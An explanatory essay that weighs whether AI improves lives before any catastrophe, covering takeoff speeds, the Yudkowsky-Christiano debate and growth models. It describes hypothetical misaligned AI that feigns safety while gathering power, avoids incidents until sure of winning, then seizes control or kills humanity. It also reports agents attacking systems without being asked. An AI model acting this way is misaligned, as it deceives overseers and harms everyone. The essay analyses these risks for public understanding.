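# Whether AI will greatly improve human lives before any sudden catastrophe

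## The question and the main answers to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as writing programs, proving theorems and reading medical scans. Many of the people who build and study it expect large gains in health, income and knowledge. Many also think it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. They disagree about whether the gains will reach most people before any disaster, and whether a disaster would come without warning or after years of visible trouble.

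The usual labels, "optimist" and "pessimist", combine three separate questions. How much will AI improve human lives before any catastrophe? Will the abilities of AI systems, or their effects on the world, jump suddenly or grow along a trend that people can follow? And would a jump be catastrophic?

Suppose someone expects AI tutors and cheap diagnosis to reach most villages in poor countries by 2029. By 2032, they expect new drugs to cure several common cancers and the average income to have risen by half. In 2035, they expect the AI systems that run most factories and laboratories to turn on their owners, and everyone to be dead within a month. This person expects more good from AI than many self-described optimists do, and also expects it to end the human race. Someone else could agree with every prediction before 2035 but expect a sudden cure for ageing that year instead of a catastrophe.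 A catastrophe could also be gradual. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) surveys experts' statements and finds predicted routes to extinction that range from a sudden takeover by one system to a gradual handover, in which AI replaces people in one economic and political role after another.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, but exact definitions vary. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, uses the stricter definition of AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional.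 The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most authors discuss reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces its more capable successors. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had begun across the industry and that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the possibility seriously but see a gap between tasks with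 checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment is the most common reason people give for expecting an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. A warning shot is an event in which AI causes or nearly causes harm, alerting society while there is still time to act.

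The point of no return is the moment after which people could no longer prevent the catastrophe, and it can come well before anyone is harmed. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast of the next few years, puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027 and the killing of humanity in mid-2030. In the forecast, cures for most diseases and the end of poverty come between those dates. "Benefits before the catastrophe" can therefore mean either benefits before people die or benefits during the interval, the time between AI becoming widely useful and any point of no return. The benefits in *AI 2027* are enormous if counted up to 2030, but by the end of 2027 they consist of a booming economy and very good software.

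### Speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long this takes, but there is no agreed scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as cited by the research group AI Impacts, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers a test based on the world economy, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

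A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now takes roughly twenty years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore feel extremely fast to anyone living through it, and Bostrom would probably class it as moderate. Davidson uses a third measure, the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

None of these measures captures whether progress is smooth. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, separates speed, which is how quickly capabilities improve, from continuity, which is whether they improve along a predictable path. A discontinuity is a step in capability or impact far larger than the earlier trend would produce in the same time. For example, a test score that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but this fast growth is continuous if the first few months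 are enough to predict the rest. If a score that doubles every two years jumps eightfold overnight and then returns to its old pace, it makes six years of progress at once, so its growth is slow but discontinuous. Without the jump, its growth would be slow and continuous. If the score that doubles monthly also had a jump, its growth would be fast and discontinuous.

Continuity and speed both matter for safety. If progress is continuous, engineers can test safety measures on weaker systems with some confidence that they will also work on stronger ones. Speed determines how many rounds of testing and repair they get. Davidson put the probability of a takeoff in less than a year at about 15% even if there is no discontinuity. In that case, continuity would help little because engineers would have few chances to find and fix problems.

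### Jumps in the laboratory and jumps in the world

AI systems can become far more capable before the world outside changes much. Davidson calls the growth of ability "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of effects "impact takeoff". Diffusion comes between the two and is the spread of a technology into ordinary use, including the changes in law and organisation that this needs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor further distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products from them, and the decisions of people and firms to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so an AI that designs a drug in an afternoon does not by itself shorten the clinical trial.

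Conversely, progress can be smooth in the laboratory while change outside it is sudden. One cause is compounding, as the online essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. If AI produces a hundred-thousandth of world output, and its output grows tenfold every year while everything else grows by 3%, the whole economy grows by about 3%, 3%, 4%, 11% and 76% in the first five years. AI's growth rate is constant throughout, but an economist watching total output would see almost no change in growth for the first three years.

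Davidson describes another cause, misalignment. As long as AI systems do what people want, human decisions about where to use them limit their effects. If misaligned systems realised they could overpower humanity and tried to, those decisions would stop mattering and the effects could grow very suddenly. For AI that stays under control, Davidson expected the share of cognitive tasks it can do to rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, and actual use to take about ten years to cover a similar range.

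The same laboratory progress could thus bring slow benefits and sudden harm, because a cure has to go through trials, regulators and hospitals, while an attack requires no approval. This difference in speed is not certain, because Davidson also allows that well-behaved superhuman AI might persuade regulators quickly and in good faith, in which case the benefits could also arrive quickly.

### Five answers

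Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the risk of extinction from AI, expects AI to bring little benefit before a sudden catastrophe. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he wrote that on his main view "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thinks regulation and slow institutions will keep weaker AI from changing much before the catastrophe.

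*AI 2027* lets readers choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned superintelligence makes people rich and healthy for about two years while it gathers power, then suddenly kills them with biological weapons. Hardly anyone in the story expects this, because the good years look like proof that the AI is safe.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects weaker AI to have already transformed the world by the time the most powerful AI arrives. He reasons that before anyone builds a given system, someone will build a slightly worse version with nearly as large an effect. His argument is about whether AI will bring benefits early and whether it will advance in sudden jumps, and it leaves open whether the eventual outcome will be good.

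Amodei expects AI to bring both great benefits and serious risks. He believes that it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. The risks, he writes, "depend heavily on the choices made" by developers and governments, and he wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

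Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's benefits to arrive only as fast as institutions adapt, with no sudden break. In 2025 they predicted that the large economic and social effects would take decades, and they rejected fast takeoff. In 2026, writing with Bommasani, they called AI transformative and predicted that its capabilities would continue to improve quickly, but still held that the speed of its effects depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

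Few people hold one of these answers with certainty. Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual change, still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Other authors classify the views differently. Amadori and colleagues sort experts by whether they predict dominance by whoever builds superintelligence first, extinction, or the replacement of human workers in a world that otherwise stays much the same. That scheme suits questions of national security, but it groups Yudkowsky with *AI 2027*, although they describe the years before the catastrophe in opposite ways. Kapoor and colleagues chart people on two axes, by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Neither axis shows whether someone expects good years before a catastrophe.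 Many AI executives fall in the same corner of the chart as some of the industry's harshest critics, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles.

### What each kind of evidence could show

Theoretical arguments can show that an outcome is possible or that a popular inference fails, but not how often such cases occur. Yudkowsky, for example, offers one of his own scenarios as a counterexample to the idea that an AI with 95% of its successor's design must have a comparable share of its effect. Models and written scenarios work out what follows from stated assumptions, so their results are only as reliable as those assumptions. For example, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 25% with a median guess that training AGI by 2020 methods would take 10^36 calculations, and at about 40% with a median guess of 10^31.

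The history of technology offers evidence on whether jumps are common. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. Tests of AI systems can reveal a jump in capability as it happens, though Sarma and colleagues caution that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because the best systems reach the top of the scale. Tests also don't show how an ability affects people's lives, so researchers need trials in clinics, schools and workplaces to measure that. Large, quick gains in such trials, followed by quick adoption, would count against both Yudkowsky's answer and Kapoor and Narayanan's. Slow gains would fit both, since the two are the most and least alarming of the five answers but include much the same prediction about the near future.

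Incident records can show whether AI systems already act against their makers' intentions and whether people respond when they do. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei cites the episode as one of two reasons for slowing down. Years without incidents are harder to interpret, because a safe AI would cause no incidents, and the AI in *AI 2027* also causes none until it is sure of winning.

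Surveys and forecasts record what informed people believe and how their beliefs change. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has almost no settled forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against. Changing only the wording of a question can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Economic models start from a probability of catastrophe and a size of benefit, and calculate how much risk would be worth taking. They can show how much a decision to speed up or slow down AI development depends on those two numbers, but the numbers have to come from elsewhere.

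## Arguments over whether weaker AI changes the world first

Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to make. Christiano assumes that this AI would be nearly as useful. If the best AI could make the world economy grow by 100% a year, a cruder one might make it grow by 50%, and people would use the cruder one as soon as they had it. World economic growth would therefore speed up before the most powerful AI existed. Christiano expects the gap to last years, rather than months or decades.

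Christiano also argues from profit, in a passage that Yudkowsky answers in their 2021 exchange. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train an AI that merely transformed it, and would have earned six months of enormous profits. Investors who understood this would not wait for the better version. Christiano makes the same argument about armies. A rival who spent less money sooner would already have a large military advantage and could use it to take the latecomer's property.

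If he is right, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that is already changing very fast. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that such a gradual takeoff would let researchers test their safety methods on weaker AI and give governments reasons to act before the situation became desperate. But many companies and countries would shape the outcome, so nobody could steer it alone. In a fast takeoff, the safety methods would have to work without trial and error, although the first group to build a very powerful AI could apply them without persuading anyone else.

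### The output-doubling test

Christiano made his argument testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Output takes about 14 years to double at 5% growth and about 23 years at 3%, which is closer to the recent average. Christiano also expects output to double in eight years before it doubles in two, which means growth of about 9% a year before growth of about 41%. This second prediction would give an earlier sign of whether he is right.

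The test depends on how quickly growth accelerates, and even a "slow" takeoff can involve extreme acceleration. Suppose world growth is 5% one year and the rate then doubles every year, to 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 160%. Output first doubles within a single year when growth reaches 160%, but it more than tripled over the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the growth rate instead triples every year, from 5% to 15%, 45% and 135%, output doubles in the last of those years after growing only 84% over the previous four, so the takeoff counts as fast. The difference between Christiano's "slow" and "fast" can therefore be two or three years of warning.

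AI Impacts found no exceptions to the slow pattern in the past five thousand years. This supports Christiano's view only if AI changes the economy roughly as earlier technologies did, and Yudkowsky thinks it won't. He says he is happy to argue that output will not double over four years before it first doubles within one year, provided that an AI dismantling the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling.

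### Precursors with little effect

Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth to continue until the moment of the catastrophe. He accepts that every powerful AI will have a precursor, but denies that the precursor must have nearly as large an effect. Most of his reply consists of counterexamples. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and ended up with a tenth of its value. No currency released a year before Bitcoin had most of its design and attracted a tenth as many transactions.

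The business examples are weaker than they look, because Christiano's claim is about the time before the better product arrives, when the slightly worse one is the best available. An online shop slightly worse than Amazon has few customers because Amazon exists, but it might have had a great many if Amazon had opened two years later.

The first nuclear reactor is a better example. It was a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago, and an hour before it first sustained a chain reaction, it was already very close to doing so. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about one 22,000th of its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% increase in the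 factor can therefore turn a pile that does nothing into one that could melt.

Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could have a threshold like this. If each improvement helps an AI find, on average, slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, its progress dies out and its owners have a moderately useful research tool. If each improvement leads to slightly more than one, the improvements keep multiplying. The two systems could be almost identical, and a company could go from the weaker to the stronger by using ten times as many chips.

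Christiano replies that AI mediocre at improving AI will exist before AI that is great at it. Human researchers are already improving AI at a measurable rate, so AI's contribution would start small and add to theirs. When it overtook them, it would be about as fast as they were. He imagines AI first doubling the speed of the whole field, doubling it again within six months, and again within another three. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the doublings together would take 12 + 6 + 3 + ... = 24 months.

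Christiano's own scenario therefore also ends in an explosion, and its two years are too short for a four-year doubling of world output. His test will come out as he expects only if AI is already transforming the economy before it begins to speed up research so sharply. He expects it will be, and thinks the industry will probably have revenues in the trillions of dollars by then, with investment to match.

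Yudkowsky doubts that so much money would be going to the right place. He points out that the Wright brothers' budget was a tiny part of what the world spent on transport, and that the first atomic pile was a small project compared with all military research. Similarly, AI companies could invest trillions in one approach while a small team spends a billion on another, on which nobody else has spent even a tenth as much. Christiano's argument from profit works only if investors can tell which approach will pay.

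Christiano answers that large, easy gains are common only where few people have looked for them. When the AI company DeepMind built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, he says, it made several years of progress quickly because only individual programmers and small groups had worked on the problem before. He thinks it could not do the same in a field where competitors had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from a total of $100 billion over the whole history of AI to $1 trillion in a single year.

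### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considers evolution the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees have, in Yudkowsky's rough estimate, at least 95% of the mental machinery that humans have, but less than 10% of the effect on the planet. They cannot drive cars or travel into space even a tenth as well as humans can. If AI developers are now building the equivalent of chimpanzees, a small improvement could produce a system that outthinks every human institution, even though earlier systems had changed the world very little.

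Astral Codex Ten adds a comparison of brain sizes. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees are only somewhat cleverer than rhesus monkeys, but humans developed language, mathematics and eventually nuclear weapons. AI developers also make their systems many times larger every few years, and most of these increases could have little effect before one has a very large effect.

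Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding in forests, where a talent for science or engineering is of almost no use. A few small changes might have made them far better at technology, but selection did not favor those changes. AI companies, by contrast, earn money when their systems are useful. If a simple change would make an AI ten times better at engineering, they will look for it early and sell the result. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and goes from no sales to millions overnight. A firm interested in profit would have opened the department much sooner.

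Yudkowsky grants that this makes the two histories different and that AI's path should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, but he disputes the conclusion that it will be smooth. In his view, chimpanzees are useless to an employer because their abilities are not general. Building a nuclear power plant takes chemistry, metallurgy, physics and planning, and no animal evolved to do any of these. Humans can do all of them with brains that evolution shaped for chipping stone tools and outwitting one another. He concludes that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must add a huge number of abilities at once. AI researchers could find a similar change whether or not they were seeking profit.

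The example shows that such a change is possible, at least in brains, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely AI developers are to go straight from a nearly useless system to an overwhelming one. Christiano argued in 2018 that because breadth is so valuable, designers would accept worse performance in other respects to get it early. The first broadly capable AI systems would then be weak. Language models have developed in roughly this way. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt almost any task that people could put into words, but it did most of them badly. Its successors have become better at most of them over several generations.

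Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that GPT-3's breadth was shallow, the result of memorising patterns in enormous amounts of text, and that deeper general ability had yet to be discovered. Several years of useful and fairly general AI do not rule that out, but they make the chimpanzee a poor model for the systems that come before the dangerous one, since people already pay for those earlier systems. Alexander, who is closer to Yudkowsky on the overall danger, also thought after the debate that the comparison deserves little weight.

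### Whether regulation keeps useful AI off the market

Yudkowsky expects governments and other institutions to prevent weaker AI from changing much, even if it is highly capable. His favourite example is vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, and the rest of the time goes on trials, approval and manufacture, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. He says the same of housing, where the main obstacle is permission to build, and of self-driving cars. He has even suggested (seriously, according to Astral Codex Ten) that the world could end before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars.

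He concludes that cleverness brings rewards in the modern economy only when there is enough of it to get round the rules. His example is Bitcoin. Governments shut down earlier digital currencies but could not stop Bitcoin, which grew to be worth about a trillion dollars. An AI that could get round most regulation would be powerful enough to overthrow governments, and he thinks it would kill us.

Christiano points to the parts of the economy that governments allow to grow, such as factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries may refuse to let AI build these, but he finds it hard to believe that every country will refuse. The growth could also come from only a few firms. He notes that Google alone was about 1% of the American economy in 2021, and imagines that it and its closest competitors could reach 10–20%.

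Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for medicine and housing, and weakest for software. He conceded this when he and Christiano discussed where income from AI might jump, and suggested programming tools and romantic chatbots because few regulations apply to them. If AI's early effects are mostly in lightly regulated areas, Christiano could be right about output while Yudkowsky is right about much of daily life. Data centres, chip factories and robots could double world output in four years, which would meet Christiano's test, while drug trials took as long as before and patients still waited for new cancer treatments.

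### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several hours looking for a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled before the end of the world, with little success. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually, with income from OpenAI's new programming model, Codex, starting below $10 million a year and roughly doubling every year. Yudkowsky thought income might grow less steadily, but said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

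Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a bet when they discussed world economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, and agreed that if AI caused it, events would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. But Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when everyone was about to die. Christiano accepted that their real disagreement might produce no observable difference until very late, and asked Yudkowsky, in that case, to stop claiming that events had supported his view.

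AI revenue in the years before any takeoff can provide some evidence about which view is right. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff thinks that AI's annual revenue could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion when the dangerous system appears, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. If revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have been ruled out, so this view gave that outcome a two-thirds chance. A believer in gradual takeoff expected revenue to pass $1 billion, so the observation favours the gradual view by three to two. At $100 billion, four steps have been ruled out and the ratio is three to one. Someone who began with Christiano's one-in-three probability of a fast takeoff would then put it at one in seven.

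The calculation depends heavily on that range. A believer in fast takeoff can reasonably say that ordinary AI was always going to earn billions, since translation alone is a large industry and computers have done some of it for decades. On that view, revenue of $100 billion is hardly evidence against a fast takeoff. Only revenue in the trillions would be, because an AI industry that large would have changed the world before the dangerous system existed.

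### Output and the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. Safety depends on what happens before the point of no return, and he sees no reason why that should coincide with faster growth. Growth rises only after AI has acquired certain abilities and companies have spent time building products and getting people to use them. The abilities that would let AI take control from people may be quite different. An AI that was excellent at persuasion or hacking might be able to take control while contributing little to growth. The delays are likely to differ too, because an AI seeking power only has to neutralise its opponents, whereas a new product has to reach customers all over the world.

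Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still close to the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Someone watching only the output figures would have noticed nothing unusual until more than a century after most of the conquered peoples had lost any chance of stopping the Europeans. Kokotajlo admits that the comparison is loose, since conquest by other people is very different from failure to control a machine, but it shows that a moderate advantage can settle who has power well before it makes the world richer.

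Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by the conditions just before the point of no return rather than by economic output. He would look at whether there have been warning shots, how widely people understand the risk, whether several groups have AI of similar strength, how much their systems differ, and how strange the world has become. A takeoff could be slow by these standards and fast by Christiano's if useful inventions took years to spread while everyone could see the danger growing. Christiano has told Kokotajlo that he still expects economic growth to rise first. He thinks AI will shorten product development so much that companies can put each generation of AI to work before a substantially better one arrives.

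Kokotajlo's view is more persuasive as a warning about the test than as a forecast. He thinks the point of no return will probably come before faster growth, but he calls his arguments inconclusive and allows that it might come years afterwards. Economists have their own reasons to expect faster growth to be delayed. In a summary of research on technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that these can even reduce output at first, while firms pay to reorganise.

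Output can also understate how far AI has advanced. If AI makes half of everything people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged, the same goods cost 55% of what they did, so a given income buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the income buys about 2.0 times as much. This further thousandfold fall in price raises living standards by only about a tenth. That is a reasonable measure of how much better people's lives are, because they still have to pay for the other half, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it to judge how powerful AI had become.

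### Whether intelligence can grow without limit

Yudkowsky's conclusion does not depend much on the order of events. Several times in 2021, he granted for the sake of argument that AI might make a lot of money first, or even double the economy, and answered that everyone would still die. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that the subject of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, summarizes their view that if people rush to build AI smarter than themselves, it will most likely use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity in the process. They do not claim to be certain, and compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.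 Their position is compatible with AI bringing great benefits for a decade beforehand, or none at all.

All of this assumes that AI can become much more intelligent than people and that intelligence brings great power. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker disputes both assumptions. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such events reward clever insults over truth, but stood by his view that most scenarios of extinction by AI are preposterous. He began with the best-known scenario, in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

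Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes and replies to Pinker's main argument. Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence imagine intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

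Alexander answers that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why the improvement should stop just short of human level. He also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 the two joined a discussion of whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures, such as its inability to add one trophy to two. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, whereas Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by what it could do. In 2023 Pinker doubted that chatbots would improve exponentially. By the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

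Alexander uses evidence from psychology to argue that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other primates. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in these skills.

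These correlations are weaker evidence than Alexander suggests. A city's roads, schools and hospitals also tend to improve together as it gets richer, though they are separate things. Each generation of AI has had more computing power and more training than the last, so almost every score would rise even if the underlying skills were separate. The correlations do show that developers have a method for improving many skills at once, and Alexander's case for eventual superhuman AI requires little more than that. An AI that was better than people at hacking, persuasion, biology and military planning would be dangerous even if these were four unrelated skills. In Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Rand asks Alexander what the machine is supposed to be smarter *at*. He could simply answer that it would be smarter at everything that matters in a conflict.

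The structure of intelligence does matter to whether AI improves in sudden jumps. If one core ability lies behind all the others, as Yudkowsky believes, a single discovery could improve every skill at once and leave people no chance to use weaker versions. If the skills are largely separate, AI will overtake people at programming in one year and at laboratory work in another. People would then have years to use it for the tasks it had mastered while doing the rest themselves. Pinker's view of intelligence, if correct, thus supports Christiano's expectation of early benefits. The uneven progress that Kapoor and colleagues describe, rapid in tasks with checkable answers and slower in open-ended research, fits Pinker's view reasonably well.

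### Whether the need for experiment prevents a jump

Pinker's point about experiment is a stronger objection to the idea of a sudden takeoff. If a research project spends half its time on thought and half on waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks infinitely fast can only halve the total time. If experiments take up a tenth of the time, the greatest possible gain is tenfold. Further increases in intelligence therefore speed up research less and less. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania describes discussing a similar thesis about diminishing returns with Pinker by email.

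Yudkowsky gives an example that supports the other side. He imagines minds that run a million times faster than ours, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and asks whether they would still need a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip. Simple division gives 47 seconds. But chip makers also have to build factories and test the chips, and Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that at such speeds other inputs would matter more than thought. The true figure could be anywhere between a minute and a year and a half, and the example does not narrow that range.

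Fields differ greatly in how much experiment they need. Mathematics needs none, so the solution of Navier–Stokes is weak evidence of how fast AI could advance in biology. Software is nearly as easy, because a program can run a test in seconds and a hacker can try thousands of attacks in a day. Experiments on AI itself require expensive chips, but no patients. Medicine is at the other extreme, because testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. A cleverer AI could shorten the wait, but not eliminate it, by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once and learning more from old data.

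Progress is therefore slow in most fields where people hope for large improvements in health, but fast in some where AI could do harm, so the need for experiments may not keep people safe. That need does count against Yudkowsky's most extreme expectation, in which the economy looks normal until an AI builds microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. No one has built such machines, and even a brilliant designer would probably have to make and test many that failed. The AI would have to get laboratories, materials and time without people noticing.

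*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. In that ending, the AI cures diseases and covers prairies and icecaps with factories before it attacks. Pinker presents this as an example of doomsday thinking that he finds hard to take seriously. Yet the story allows for the need for experiment, the limit he insists on. The AI does its experiments and builds its factories during the good years, with the consent of people who are benefiting. In a world like that, the need for experiment would delay the catastrophe by a couple of years, and most of the benefits would arrive in those years.

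## Models and scenarios of the interval before a catastrophe

How long the good years would last depends largely on how quickly AI could improve itself once it did most AI research. A short formula from growth economics gives the main idea.

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given number of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or a smaller number of smarter ones. Suppose this extra research multiplies the rate of progress, meaning the proportional growth rate of A, by 2^λ. Suppose also that each doubling of A divides that rate by 2^β, because the easy improvements run out. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as the ratio r = λ/β exceeding 1.

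If β = 1, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(r−1). Each doubling therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the last with r = 1.2, and 1.15 times as long with r = 0.8. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. If the first takes six months, all ten take just under three years with r = 1.2, five years with r = 1, and ten years with r = 0.8.

The formula has a threshold at r = 1, much like the one in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, but an AI just above it would take years to explode. It would also be hard to tell which side of the threshold AI was on, because the first three doublings would take 16 months with r = 1.2 and 21 months with r = 0.8, and measurements of software efficiency are too rough to distinguish the two quickly.

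The formula also has no ceiling, so with r = 1.2 it gives infinite efficiency after 46 months, which is impossible. According to a note in *AI 2027*, if ordinary research would reach the limits of a technique in five to ten years, AI that sped up research a hundredfold would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

### Chips and experiments

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and better software does not supply more chips. Thomas Kwa estimates how much this matters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He models research output as labour raised to one power multiplied by computing power raised to another, with the exponent on labour ranging from about 0.1 to 0.35. A hundred times as much labour with the same chips would therefore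 produce only 1.6 to 5 times as much research.

These numbers also imply a value for r. If AI did all the research and its owners bought no more chips, λ would equal the exponent on labour. Kwa puts β between 0.3 and 1, so r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2, and the midpoints of the ranges for λ and β give about a third. At that value, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the last, so the explosion would die out. But companies keep buying chips, and Kwa expects computing power to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Progress could then be extremely fast, though much of the speed would come from the added chips.

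The same shortage slows the AI in *AI 2027*. In March 2027 a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirtyfold. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because about half of it comes from more computing power rather than better algorithms. When AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

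AI could partly overcome the shortage of chips for research by choosing better experiments. If it learned twice as much from each one, the effect would be like doubling the number of chips. AI researchers call this skill "research taste", and forecasts of the time to superintelligence depend on it more than on anything else.

### Two forecasting models

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows the group's earlier *AI 2027* with a more careful model. Its inputs include the growth of the leading company's computing power and staff, how quickly ideas become harder to find, and how quickly AI's research taste improves. Another input is METR's "time horizon", the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The group runs thousands of simulations with different values for these inputs. Some values come from data, but the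 group says the rest are intuitive guesses.

The model has three main milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can do all of an AI company's programming. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also has the research taste of the best human and so makes human researchers unnecessary. The third is a superintelligence, which must beat the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional.

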